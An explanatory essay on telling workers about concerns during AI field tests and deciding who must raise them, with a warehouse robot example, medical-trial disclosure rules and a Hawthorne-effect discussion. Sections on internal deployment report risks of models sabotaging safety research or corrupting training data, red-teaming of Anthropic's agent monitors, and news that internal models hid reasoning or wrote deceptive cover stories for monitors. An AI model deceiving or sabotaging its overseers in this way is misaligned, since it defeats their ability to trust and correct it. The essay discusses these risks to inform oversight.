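# Telling workers about concerns during AI field tests, and who must raise them

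## AI field tests and the people inside them

An AI field test is a time-limited trial of an AI system with real staff in real working conditions, before a company decides whether to adopt or release the system. For example, a warehouse tries out a picking robot for a few months, or an AI developer lets its own engineers use a model that is not yet on sale. During the test, employees keep doing their ordinary jobs, and their experience becomes part of the result.

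Someone in a test may have a concern, meaning a reasoned but not yet proven worry that the system or the test may cause harm. The type of test and the people involved partly determine whether the company should tell the workers in the test about the concern, and whose job it is to raise it.

### How a field test differs from other trials

The closest legal match to an AI field test is "testing in real-world conditions" under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines this as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. These aims are narrower than those of most workplace trials, where the company mainly wants to know whether a tool is worth buying. *Article 60*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu,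 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It requires the company to submit a written testing plan to a national authority, obtain approval and finish within six months, with a possible extension of six more. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, approval is automatic in countries whose law allows that.

A laboratory evaluation leaves out the workplace. For AI models, it is often a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with automatic scoring. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a high benchmark score does not imply that people using the model will do better at real tasks. Robots also go from the laboratory to the workplace. The logistics company GXO (2024) announced that it was assessing Apollo, a humanoid robot from the Texas firm Apptronik, in a laboratory and would move it to a working distribution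 centre once it was ready. This step matters in EU law because the AI Act, according to the copy at agora.eto.tech, exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

Laboratory and field tests can give different results for the same system. The US standards agency NIST (2025) ran a pilot in which chatbots went through "model testing" with prepared prompts and "field testing" with human users. On a scale where 10 is the highest risk, a chatbot that had to discuss television series without spoilers scored 2.29 in model testing and 4.29 in field testing. A meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing and 2.80 in field testing. These example scores from a small pilot are weak evidence about chatbots in general, but they are a reason not to substitute a laboratory result for a field result. NIST's field testers were also told to imagine that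 they wanted a recipe or a trip, whereas people in a workplace test have a real job to do, for an employer who can dismiss them.

A full rollout starts once the company has decided to adopt the system, but in practice the difference between a field test and a rollout can be small. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), the two companies will expand their trials of Apollo in live warehouses from 2027 and plan the first deployment in North America for late that year. Up to 1,000 robots would follow over four years if the trials meet agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations. This is still a field test because the rollout depends on the result, but the people running it already have a planned deployment date to meet.

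Academic experiments differ from company tests in their aim and usually in their rules. In a randomised controlled trial of AI, researchers assign people by chance to work with or without the system to estimate its effect. A company's test needs no comparison group, and people outside the company may never see the data. Researchers also follow rules that protect human subjects. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real use, calls for participants to give informed consent and to receive training and a plain-language account of the system's known failure modes. An employer that tries a new tool on its staff does not normally need approval from an ethics board.

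Some ethicists think this difference in treatment is hard to defend. In *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*, Hosseini, Nyholm and colleagues (2023) argue that bringing an uncertain new technology into a workplace is itself a social experiment, because its effects become clear only in use. They add that employees may feel pressure to do things that they would rather not do and that their contracts do not mention. Their main case is the warehouse, where they cite figures showing that serious injury rates between 2016 and 2019 were 50 per cent higher at Amazon sites with robots than at those without. The figures are a reason for companies not to assume that a robot will make a site safer, although they cannot establish that the robots caused the injuries, since the two groups of warehouses may have differed in other ways, such as the pace of work.

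### Four kinds of field test

In a **workplace pilot of a bought-in tool**, a company tries another firm's product in one office, hospital ward or warehouse before signing a larger contract. The AI Act would call the product's developer the provider and the company using it the deployer. The provider knows how the product is designed, while the deployer knows the site. The effects on staff are often gradual. Schwartz and colleagues mention changes in daily workflows, job roles and how teams make decisions, none of which a test of the tool's output would reveal.

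When a vehicle or robot is tested with staff on board or nearby, the obvious danger is physical injury. Some staff are there to step in when the machine fails, like the operators behind the wheel of Uber's self-driving test cars, and others work close by. The test period itself may be especially dangerous. An older edition of the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, refers to Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened during programming, testing, setup or repair rather than normal operation. Those studies concern an earlier generation of industrial robots, whereas humanoids such as Apollo or Figure AI's robots can also walk around the site.

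Software firms routinely try their own products on employees, a practice known as "dogfooding". The company is then both provider and deployer, so there is no outside customer to ask awkward questions. Employees may understand the product unusually well, but they may also own shares in the company, and anyone who declines to take part is turning down their employer's own product.

**Internal deployment** at an AI developer is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. Researchers define it differently. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, count only systems that are available exclusively to the developing organisation. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count any model that does "privileged" tasks inside the company,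 such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. A model that helps to train its successor would therefore stop counting under the first definition once it was released publicly, but would still count under the second. An unreleased model that only drafts routine emails would count only under the first.

Internal deployment is already common. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug a training run, and Anthropic as saying that its Mythos model was "widely used internally" late in its development. Anthropic also reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with a preview version of Mythos, which is a strong reason to keep using such a model whether or not it is released. Stix and colleagues expect that some systems will only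 ever be used inside their companies. Such deployment has no end date, and it is a field test only while the company still has a decision to make about the system.

Internal deployment also differs from the other kinds in who might get hurt. A robot arm endangers the people next to it. For internal deployment, Charnock and colleagues describe risks such as a model manipulating safety research, leaving exploitable weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of later models. The engineers using the model might notice these problems first, but telling staff would not warn the people outside the company, who would suffer most of the harm.

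### Who is involved, and what they know

Most field tests have the same few roles, though one person may fill two of them and small companies may leave some empty. The table describes what is typical, but a company's rules may give someone more or less power.

| Role | Usually knows | Can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator: runs, supervises or maintains the system | How it behaves on this site, including odd events that no log explains | Pause or override it if the controls allow, and report what happened |
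| Affected co-worker: works near the system or follows its output | The effect on his or her own work and body, but little about the system | Step back, ask questions or complain |
| Test lead: runs the test day to day and decides whether it continues | The test plan, the reported incidents and the deadlines | Change, pause or end the test |
| Safety officer: looks after health and safety on the site | The site's hazards and past injuries, but not always the AI | Inspect and demand changes, and in some companies halt work |
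| Sponsor: the executive or client who wants the test done and gains if it succeeds | The budget, the contract and summaries of progress | Fund, extend or cancel the test |
| Vendor: supplies the system | The design, the known faults and sometimes incidents at other customers | Repair, update or withdraw the system |
| Outside assessor: examines the system or the test independently | Whatever the company opens to inspection | Report findings and recommend changes, but rarely stop anything |

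The people who see the most of the system often have the least say over the test. Hosseini and colleagues point out that an employee may not even be free to switch off a machine's automatic mode. Affected co-workers are the easiest to overlook, because they never chose to use the system and may have had no training on it. Schwartz and colleagues recommend that evaluators also recruit people who do not use AI, because it affects them too.

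Real tests do not always fit the table. OSHA's current manual has separate safety advice for robot manufacturers, for operators and maintenance workers, and for system integrators, the firms that fit a robot into a particular site. An integrator may know about a hazard that the manufacturer never saw. In the Apollo trials, GXO is both the sponsor and the employer of the people who will work beside the robot. Robotics & Automation News reports that GXO and Apptronik will agree on the targets for success. That is a normal commercial arrangement, and safety is among the targets, but the two parties with the most to gain will define success.

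How much an outside assessor learns depends on its access. Charnock and colleagues report that an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring the AI agents it uses internally and found several new vulnerabilities. For a separate review of the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, METR relied on existing internal documents and the company's answers to its questions. An assessor who works only from documents will probably miss what staff did not write down.

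### An invented example: the warehouse trial

In this invented case, a company tests an AI-guided robot arm in a warehouse for twelve weeks. The arm works beside 40 pickers, who collect goods for customers' orders. During the trial, a technician sees the arm make three fast movements and cannot explain them. The company has promised everyone on site a raise if it judges the trial a success.

In the table's terms, the technician is an operator and the pickers are affected co-workers. The pickers stand closest to the arm, but unless they were watching, they don't know about the three movements. The vendor may know whether the same thing has happened elsewhere, but only if another customer reported it. The promise of a raise covers the technician and the pickers, and also the test lead and the safety officer if they work on site. Anyone who could report the movements or act on a report would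 therefore risk their co-workers' raises as well as their own by doing so.

### Two separate questions

Whether the company should tell the pickers about the three movements is a question of what people exposed to a possible danger are entitled to know. The duty to raise the matter falls first on whoever knows about it, in this case the technician.

Either question can have a clear answer while the other has none. Suppose the company's rules require the technician to report any unexplained movement to the test lead within the hour. The technician does so, and the test lead slows the arm down while the vendor investigates, but the pickers may never hear about the movements. Suppose instead that the technician mentions the movements over lunch, and by evening all 40 pickers know. They can keep their distance from the arm, but if reporting is nobody's job, the test lead may still not know about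 the problem a week later.

Existing rules and frameworks also treat informing people and raising concerns as separate matters. For tests that the AI Act covers, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61* requires participants to give informed consent beforehand, after receiving clear and relevant information. A rule like that does not settle which employee has to speak up about a strange movement in week five. The code of conduct that Schwartz and colleagues propose lists the system's known failure modes and, as a separate item, explains how to report harm or unexpected behaviour. Hosseini and colleagues work with five ethical principles from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, which also separate respect for people's autonomy from making clear who is responsible for what.

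The answers affect each other in practice, since a picker who knows about the movements can report the next one. But a person can consistently believe that the technician must report at once and that the pickers should hear nothing until someone has checked the arm. Someone else can just as consistently believe that the pickers have a right to know today and that finding and reporting faults is the company's job, not any single worker's duty.

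## What counts as a concern, and when it is solid enough to pass on

A concern needs a reason, such as an odd movement, a gap in the test plan or a fault in a similar machine elsewhere, but it does not need proof. A bad feeling about a robot arm is not yet a concern, although a test lead would do well to ask what prompted it. A concern also has to be about harm, so a technician's view that the arm is too slow to be worth the money does not count, even if it is right.

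The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *What is an Allegation* similarly defines an allegation as an assertion of impropriety or inadequacy "the validity of which has not been established". People can therefore bring a matter to the regulator without first proving it. An allegation often implies wrongdoing, whereas a concern can be about a machine that everyone has handled properly.

### Hazards, near misses, incidents and complaints

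Safety bodies disagree about what "incident" means. *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), a workbook from the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace safety regulator, uses the word for events and conditions that could have hurt someone but did not. If someone is hurt, the event is an "accident". In the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an "AI incident" is an event in which an AI system has led to actual harm, and an event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard". Two incidents in a progress report could therefore be two injuries or none, so a test plan should define the word. The table below uses the OECD's sense of "incident" and the British sense of "hazard" and "near miss".

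| Term | Meaning | In the warehouse trial |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | A reasoned, unproven worry that the system or the test may cause harm | The technician thinks that the three fast movements may come from a fault that could injure a picker |
| Hazard | Something with the potential to cause harm | A heavy arm moves quickly within reach of people |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | The arm swings through a spot that a picker has just left |
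| Incident | An event that caused harm | The arm breaks a picker's wrist |
| Complaint | An expression of dissatisfaction, usually with a request to put something right | A picker wants back a break that the company cut for the trial |
| General objection to AI | A view about AI as a whole that no fact about this test would settle | A picker thinks that warehouses should not use robots |

A concern, unlike a hazard, exists only once someone has thought of it. The three movements were near misses if a picker was within reach. The Health and Safety Executive recommends investigating near misses because it is often pure luck whether anyone gets hurt, and because witnesses are more likely to tell the truth when nobody was hurt. In its example, a worker readily admits after a near miss that he turned the wrong valve because all the valves look the same. If someone had been scalded, he might say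 only that he doesn't know how it happened.

One person's remarks can fit several rows of the table. The picker who wants the break back may add that tired people step too close to the arm, and that part is a concern. Someone who dislikes all robots can still notice a real fault in this one. Test leads should therefore sort reports by their content, not by their own opinion of the person reporting.

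### Safety concerns and welfare concerns

A safety concern, such as the technician's worry about the three movements, is about injury, damage or loss of control, whether it affects staff or outsiders. A welfare concern is about strain, workload, monitoring, or the loss of skill or work among the people in the test. For example, a picker may notice that the arm now sets the pace of the whole aisle, and that the company now compares each person's speed with the machine's.

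The two kinds can overlap, since a pace that wears people out may lead to an injury. One violent movement can be enough for a safety concern, whereas evidence of strain usually builds up over weeks, through many small remarks. Some AI developers, including Anthropic, also consider the possible welfare of the AI system, but it is unclear whether their staff have a set route for reporting concerns about it.

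### The threshold problem

Most worries would turn out to be wrong if everyone in a test were told about all of them, but waiting for proof of danger might mean waiting until someone is injured. Four things affect how solid a concern should be before it is passed on.

The Health and Safety Executive and the OECD both define risk as a combination of severity, meaning how bad the harm would be, and likelihood, meaning how probable it is. The strength of the evidence is a separate matter. A technician who has watched the arm for one afternoon and an engineer who has studied 1,000 hours of logs may both put the chance of a dangerous fault at 2 per cent. Another day of watching could easily change the technician's estimate but would hardly change the engineer's. The OECD also lists reversibility among the dimensions of harm, which matters here because a company can withdraw a mistaken warning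 but cannot undo the loss of a hand.

A low bar leads to false alarms because there are many chances during a test for something to look wrong. Suppose the arm has a 2 per cent chance each working day of doing something harmless but alarming. Over the 60 working days of a twelve-week trial, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70 per cent. With several people watching for several kinds of trouble, a false alarm is almost certain.

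A high bar delays warnings, which can cost far more. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the three movements come from a fault that will seriously injure a picker before the trial ends. The injury would cost $1 million in total, including treatment and lost earnings. Warning the 40 pickers would cost $3,000 in briefing time and slower work. It would halve the chance of the injury because the pickers would keep their distance.

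- If the company says nothing, the expected cost is 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20,000.
- If it warns the pickers, the expected cost is $3,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $13,000.

The warning is worth giving even though there is a 98 per cent chance that no such fault exists. In general, a warning is worth giving when *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability of the harm, *r* is the share of the harm that the warning would prevent, *H* is the cost of the harm and *C* is the cost of the warning. With these figures, that means any probability above 0.6 per cent. If the arm could crush only $5,000 worth of goods, the warning would save at most $2,500, so it would not be worth $3,000 even if the fault were certain.

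The same formula shows how false alarms do damage. If the pickers have sat through several needless briefings and pay little attention, a warning might prevent only a tenth of the harm. The break-even probability then rises to 3 per cent, and the 2 per cent signal no longer justifies a warning. All these figures are invented, and in a real test nobody would know *p* with any precision. But where the harm is severe, the decision whether to warn is often the same across a wide range of guesses.

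Companies sometimes disclose concerns based on weak evidence. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, OpenAI publicly disclosed "preliminary evidence" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's own safety framework.

### How medical research handles new findings

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem, because evidence of harm can build up while patients are still taking the drug. In the United States, the main rules for federally supported research on people are known as the Common Rule. The US health department's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires the information people receive before they consent to include, "when appropriate", a statement that researchers will tell them about "significant new findings" from the study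 that "may relate to the subject's willingness to continue participation" (section 116(c)(5)).

Read literally, the clause requires only a promise in the consent information to share new findings. SACHRP's *New Information Provided to Previously Enrolled Research Subjects* (2020), a set of recommendations from an advisory committee to the US health secretary, treats it as a duty to provide them. The committee notes that the rule sets no threshold for how significant a finding must be. It suggests asking whether a reasonable person would consider the information important, and gives new or increased risks as the most common examples. This test doesn't require proof of harm, only that the finding could change someone's mind about staying in the study.

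*Communicating New Information to Currently Enrolled Research Subjects* (2026), a tip sheet for ethics boards from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), reproduces the committee's more detailed scheme. A change is "minor" if it probably would not affect anyone's willingness to take part, "significant" if there is some possibility that it would, and "major" if it is likely to. The scheme also grades news by urgency. If the news is urgent and significant and treatment is still going on, researchers tell participants verbally and record that they have done so, then follow up with a written sheet to sign. Enrolled participants do not need to be told about some changes, such as an increase in the total number of subjects.

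Participants do not see everything, however. Some large trials have a data monitoring board, a small group of experts who review the results as they come in and advise the sponsor. The US medicines regulator's guidance, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (FDA, 2006), recommends that in general only the board and the statisticians who prepare its reports should see how the treatment groups compare during a trial. Doctors who knew about an early trend might recruit different patients or watch them differently, which would bias the result. Early trends are also unstable, and the more often someone checks the data, the more likely they are to find a difference due to chance.

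The FDA's example is a trial of a diabetes drug in which some patients have heart attacks. Diabetics are at higher risk of heart attacks anyway, so no single case can show that the drug is to blame. A board can compare the number of heart attacks in the two groups, which no individual doctor or patient in the trial can do. If the comparison suggests harm, the FDA says it is usually right for the board to recommend stopping on weaker evidence than it would require to show a benefit. The board can also recommend lesser steps, such as telling current participants about a new risk and asking them to consent again.

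Under this arrangement, the board sees the raw signals early, and participants hear about a risk once someone has judged that it would matter to them. The board's independence is important because people closely involved in a trial may not be fully objective about its interim data. This was part of the reason an advisory group to the National Institutes of Health proposed formal monitoring committees in 1967. The FDA accordingly advises sponsors to keep the trial's investigators and people with serious financial conflicts off the board. The agency issued newer draft guidance in February 2024 (Hayes, 2024, *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees*).

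### Two thresholds for an AI test

Most AI field tests would gain little from a full monitoring board. The main scientific reason for keeping interim results from participants is to protect a comparison between groups, and a typical company test has no comparison group. A trial with one robot arm will also produce too few events for statistics to help. Even in medicine, the FDA says that most clinical studies do not need such a board, and the sponsor remains responsible for reviewing serious individual events promptly. A test lead who hides a fault from the pickers to avoid "biasing the data" would be applying a rule meant for studies that compare groups. The case for a board is stronger when a company compares dozens of sites, or when thousands of employees use a model and the company needs to know whether errors have become more frequent.

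The rule on significant new findings is easier to apply to AI tests, because it depends on what the information would mean to the person taking part. But it applies to findings, and the technician has only three unexplained movements, which someone has to look into first. An AI test therefore needs a low threshold for telling the test lead and a higher one for telling all participants.

**To tell the test lead**, a person should only need to describe what they noticed and what harm it might lead to. They should not have to estimate a probability or rule out innocent explanations. The bar can be this low because telling one person costs little. If a report and an inspection cost $500 and halve the chance of the $1 million injury, the break-even probability is 0.1 per cent, a sixth of the figure for warning all the pickers. To limit duplicate reports, a company could copy one of the NRC's exclusions.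 A matter already in a nuclear plant's corrective action programme does not count as an allegation unless the person also asserts that the follow-up has been inadequate.

**Information passed to all participants** should be something a reasonable person would want to know before deciding whether to carry on or how close to stand. Normally it should also have survived a first check. Suppose an inspection finds 90 per cent of real faults but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound arms. If it flags a fault, the probability of a dangerous fault rises from 2 per cent to about 16 per cent. If it finds nothing, the probability falls to about 0.2 per cent. The break-even figure for warning the pickers was 0.6 per cent, so a warning is justified in the first case but not in the second.

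If the test lead switches the arm off during the inspection, the pickers are safe from it and can wait a few hours for a clear answer. If the arm keeps running, they are still exposed, without knowing it, to a 2 per cent chance of a serious injury, which is already above the threshold for a warning. So when the possible harm is severe, the test lead should either stop the system while checking or tell people at once.

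A higher threshold gives the company an excuse to stay silent, because a lead can always say that the check is not finished. Telling everyone about every concern would remove that excuse and let all 40 pickers know what to look for. This is probably the better rule for a test with five people who share a room, but in a larger test, false alarms would soon make people pay less attention. A deadline solves most of the problem. If the lead has neither confirmed nor ruled out a concern about severe harm by the end of the shift, everyone who works near the system hears about it, along with how uncertain it is. The lead also lacks the independence of a monitoring board, so a copy of each report should go to someone who gains nothing from the test's success.

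Welfare concerns fit this scheme less well. The only way to find out whether the arm's pace is wearing the pickers down may be to ask them, which reveals the concern. The test lead has little reason to avoid asking, because a question about tiredness won't cause panic and the pickers know more about how tired they are than the test lead does.

### A test case: the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2026, the news site Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The report relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. It mixed observations with opinions, and the two should count differently when deciding whom to tell.

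Some of the statements count as findings because someone with access to the models could check them. One is that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most serious safety events, including the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. This claim is specific enough that records of the models' output could confirm or refute it. But Mills gives no figures for how often this happened and doesn't name the models, so outsiders can rely only on the sources' account.

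Other statements are judgements. Whether a model is too unsafe to release depends on how much risk is acceptable and what safeguards might still be possible, and the sources disagreed. Some thought the control problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One researcher predicted that models smarter than people would be able to trick them. The fear that executives will choose profits over safety is also a judgement, about what other people will do. Two dozen sources are enough to show that more than one person is worried, but not how widely staff share the worry, and some of the sources may have been repeating the same internal discussions.

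A concern can turn into an accusation as people repeat it. In Mills's report, employees fear that executives will choose profits over safety. Two days later, The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) retold the story and wrote that staff "accuse management" of putting the technology race above safety concerns. Without new evidence, a fear about what executives would do had become a claim about what they were already doing. The same thing can happen in a warehouse when "the arm moved oddly" becomes "they know the arm is dangerous". A person who passes on a concern should therefore separate what they saw from what they think it means.

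An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow the release of models. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. In these replies, the companies described what they are doing about the risk in general and neither confirmed nor denied the cover stories.

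The reports of cover stories easily meet the low threshold because they name a behaviour and a way it could do harm. If the companies' own checks confirm them, they meet the higher threshold too. An engineer who reads a model's written reasoning to decide whether to trust its work needs to know that the reasoning may be false. The opinion that a model should never be released is less useful to that engineer, although it could still affect whether someone is willing to keep working with the model. The companies could pass it on as an opinion, along with the observations behind it and the fact that colleagues disagree.

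OpenAI had already given a more specific account of one such case. In September, Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had voiced concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a judgement, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but also explained that it had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Employees who use such a model can act on that explanation, for instance by giving it fewer permissions or checking its actions more often.

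## Should workers be told? The argument and the objections

The main argument for telling workers about concerns starts from their exposure to the system:

1. Workers in an AI field test bear some of the risk.
2. They cannot protect themselves from a risk, or decide what to do about it, if they do not know of it.
3. The employer knows of the risk or can cheaply find out.
4. Telling the workers does not cause more harm than it prevents.
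5. So the employer should tell them.

The first four statements are factual, and facts alone cannot show what anyone ought to do. The argument therefore also needs the moral principle that someone who exposes others to a risk should give them information that helps them deal with it, if this can be done without much difficulty. Most people accept this in everyday life. For example, a farmer who keeps a bull in a field that walkers cross ought to put up a sign.

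In the warehouse trial, all four statements are plausible. The pickers work within reach of the arm, and a picker who knows about the three fast movements can stand further back. The technician has already seen the movements, so the company only has to hold a short briefing.

Other tests fit the argument less well. If an unreleased model leaves a weakness in its developer's code, most of the victims may be customers, so premise 1 gives the engineers only a weak claim to hear about it. The customers have a stronger claim, but a staff briefing would not inform them. But the risk to workers includes strain as well as injury. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the psychologist Cristina Banks described a call centre that automated its easy calls. Its staff were left with only difficult calls, without a break, and became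 more stressed and anxious.

Premise 2 holds only for information that people can use. A picker can use "The arm may swing without warning, so stay behind the yellow line" but not a list of software error codes. A warning is also no substitute for a repair or a fence, because it leaves pickers to prevent their own injuries.

As for premise 3, an employer cannot tell staff about faults that nobody has found, and AI systems often fail in unexpected ways. But the employer can ask the vendor what went wrong at other sites and tell staff which situations nobody has tested yet.

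### Three things to tell

An employer can tell workers three kinds of things about a test:

- Notice of the test: the arm is on trial for twelve weeks, the company is measuring certain results, and it has not yet decided whether to keep the arm.
- Known faults: the arm's sensors sometimes miss a person who is crouching.
- Live worries: the arm has made three fast movements, and nobody knows why.

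The company can give notice once, before the test starts. The list of known faults grows during the test, and a new concern can come up at any time and may turn out to be wrong.

Informed participation means that workers take part knowing that it is a test, what problems the system is known to have, and what they may do about them. It is less than informed consent, because a fully informed worker may still have no real chance to refuse.

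### Workers as subjects of an experiment

Hosseini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without starting from a particular danger. They regard the introduction of an uncertain technology as a social experiment, so they treat employees as its subjects, much like the patients in a drug trial. They rely on van de Poel, who turned principles from medical ethics into sixteen conditions for acceptable experiments with technology. Four of these concern autonomy. The subjects must have information about the experiment, a democratically legitimate body must approve it, and the subjects must be able to influence it and to withdraw. In a warehouse, for example, employees would have a right to know that an automated vehicle might collide with them. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that employees and trade unions should also help decide whether to adopt a technology.

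If this view is right, the pickers should know that they are in a test even if the arm is very safe, because nobody should be an experimental subject without knowing it. This claim is broader than the argument from risk and easier to dispute. Companies change their tools and schedules all the time, and few people would call every change an experiment. Hosseini and colleagues limit the idea to technologies with uncertain effects, but almost all new software has uncertain effects. A more practical limit would count a period as an experiment only if the company treats it as a trial, by measuring the results before it decides.

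### Informed workers may make the test better

A separate argument for telling workers is that they will find more faults, because people are more likely to notice and report a problem if they know what to look for. A fault they find during the trial will usually cost less than one that appears after the company has bought 200 arms.

Suppose that a fault shows itself ten times during the trial. Pickers who have not been briefed have a 5 per cent chance of reporting each event, because they assume that the arm is meant to move like that. The test lead then has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, chance of receiving at least one report. If a briefing raises the chance of reporting each event to 30 per cent, that figure rises to about 97 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a change in each person's attention can greatly affect whether a trial finds a fault.

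This argument gives the company its own reason to tell workers, even when they are in no danger, as when engineers use a model that sometimes writes faulty code. But it doesn't give workers a claim to be told. If the company could find every fault from the machine's logs, the argument would no longer apply, even though the pickers would still be working next to the arm.

Briefings can also distort a test's results. Pickers who have heard about fast movements may watch for those and miss a loose gripper. They may also work around a fault so well that it causes no near misses, and the company then concludes it was harmless. Test leads can reduce both problems by asking staff to report anything odd, including anything they now do to avoid trouble.

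### Evidence on whether telling helps

In an early experiment on known faults, Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave drivers a correct, incomplete or incorrect account of the limits of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The drivers then used it repeatedly in a simulator. Those who knew the limits in advance did not lose trust when they ran into them, but those whose account had left the problems out did. Drivers also tended to forget limits they never encountered, which suggests that one briefing at the start of a twelve-week trial is not enough.

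That experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Cruise control in 2013 had a short, stable list of limits, whereas an update to an AI model can remove some faults and add others. The researchers also measured drivers' beliefs and their trust in the system, not their accidents. Still, the need for reminders is probably greater now. At the National Academies workshop, David Bates of Harvard University worried that people would oversee AI less closely as it became more accurate. Staff get very little practice in spotting a fault that appears once in a thousand uses.

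Evidence on telling workers about tests comes from a study by Rahman, Weiss and Karunakaran of more than a decade at a large online platform for freelancers, which Weiss summarised for Imperial College London. The platform first let users opt in to experiments, then assigned them without their knowledge, and finally tested many features at once, still without telling them. Workers saw constant changes that affected their income, became frustrated and apathetic, and began to feel like lab rats. The study shows that workers may notice the effects of a hidden test and resent it, but not how much of their frustration came from the secrecy, because the platform had also begun running more experiments.

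Telling workers about a test can also do harm if they are left unsure of its purpose. Tara Behrend, who gave the keynote at the National Academies workshop, described trainees in an AI-based surgical course who feared that the system would record their mistakes. They performed unnaturally, and the training was less effective. Employers should therefore tell workers what the test records, who will see it and whether it can count against them.

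None of this evidence comes from an experiment in which a company briefed only some staff, chosen at random, during a live AI trial. Such an experiment would be hard to justify, because the company would have to withhold known faults from staff at half its sites. The company could more easily compare two ways of telling staff, such as a single briefing and a weekly reminder, and count the faults they report under each.

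### How far the objections go

The table gives a verdict on each of the main objections, and the reasons follow.

| Objection | Notice of the test | Known faults | Live worries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who know that they are in a study behave differently | Succeeds for some low-risk tests | Fails | Fails |
| Unconfirmed worries cause needless alarm | Does not apply | Does not apply | Succeeds against telling everyone at once, if someone checks quickly and the workers are safe meanwhile |
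| Details are confidential or a security risk | Rarely succeeds | Succeeds against technical detail, but not against a warning | Succeeds against technical detail and can justify a short delay |
| Workers would meet the same system untested in a rollout | Succeeds when the test only compares accepted options | Fails | Fails |
| Wages already pay for the risk | Fails | Succeeds only for hazards that workers knew about when they agreed their pay | Fails |

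### People behave differently when they know they are in a study

The Hawthorne effect is a change in people's behaviour caused by knowing that they are being studied. If it makes the pickers unusually careful during the trial, the company may underestimate the danger of the arm and buy a machine that later injures someone. Telling the pickers could then cause more harm than it prevents, contrary to premise 4.

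The effect takes its name from Western Electric's Hawthorne plant near Chicago. Between 1924 and 1927, researchers there varied the lighting and recorded the output of women who assembled relays and wound coils. According to many later accounts, output rose with every change, even when the light became dimmer. Experts thought the data no longer existed until Levitt and List (2009) found them in two archives and analysed them in *Was there Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*

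Levitt and List did not find the famous pattern in the original data. The experimenters had always changed the lighting on a Monday, and output rose sharply on those days, but it rose just as much on Mondays without a change. In one analysis, output was 3 to 4 per cent higher while experiments were under way than before they began, but the difference disappeared when Levitt and List allowed for variation between rooms and months. Output had also risen substantially in a room that was no longer part of the experiments. They concluded that the data contain only weak hints of a Hawthorne effect.

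The effect can be much larger. Gosnell, List and Metcalfe (2017), in *A new approach to an age-old problem*, studied 335 captains at the airline Virgin Atlantic and more than 40,000 of their flights. The captains learned that researchers and the airline were measuring three kinds of fuel-saving behaviour. Among those who received no further treatment, two of the three became nearly 50 per cent more common than on the same captains' earlier flights. The airline's policies did not allow a comparison with an uninformed control group. The captains may have changed their behaviour simply because they realised that the airline cared about fuel.

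Giving workers notice probably distorts a test more when they have more control over what the company measures. Captains largely decide how to taxi an aircraft, but a picker cannot stop a robot arm from making a fast movement. Pickers could still change their own speed or how close they stand to the arm, so the company should interpret measurements of those behaviors with more caution.

Telling people about a study also need not spoil a comparison between groups. All the captains knew about the study, but some also received feedback, personal targets or the promise of a donation to charity. Gosnell and colleagues compared these groups with the captains who had only been told about the study and found further improvements of 1 to 10 percentage points. Similarly, a company can tell staff at every site about the measurements and compare the sites that have the arm with those without it.

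A trial should show how people will work with the arm after the company adopts it. If the company plans to tell staff about the arm's known faults at that point, then, contrary to the objection, a trial with informed staff is more realistic. A trial with uninformed staff would be more realistic only if the company planned to keep them uninformed after adoption.

#### Experiments on people who do not know

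Some researchers avoid the Hawthorne effect with natural field experiments, in which people go about their lives without knowing they are in a study. The economist John List, a prominent supporter of this method, discusses Scared Straight in an article summarised by the blog Conversable Economist (2026). This American programme took teenagers at risk of crime to meet inmates of maximum-security prisons. In a pilot, 80 to 90 per cent of participants stayed out of trouble, but the programme did not work on a larger scale. According to the blog, small studies can mislead partly because participants react to the attention they receive.

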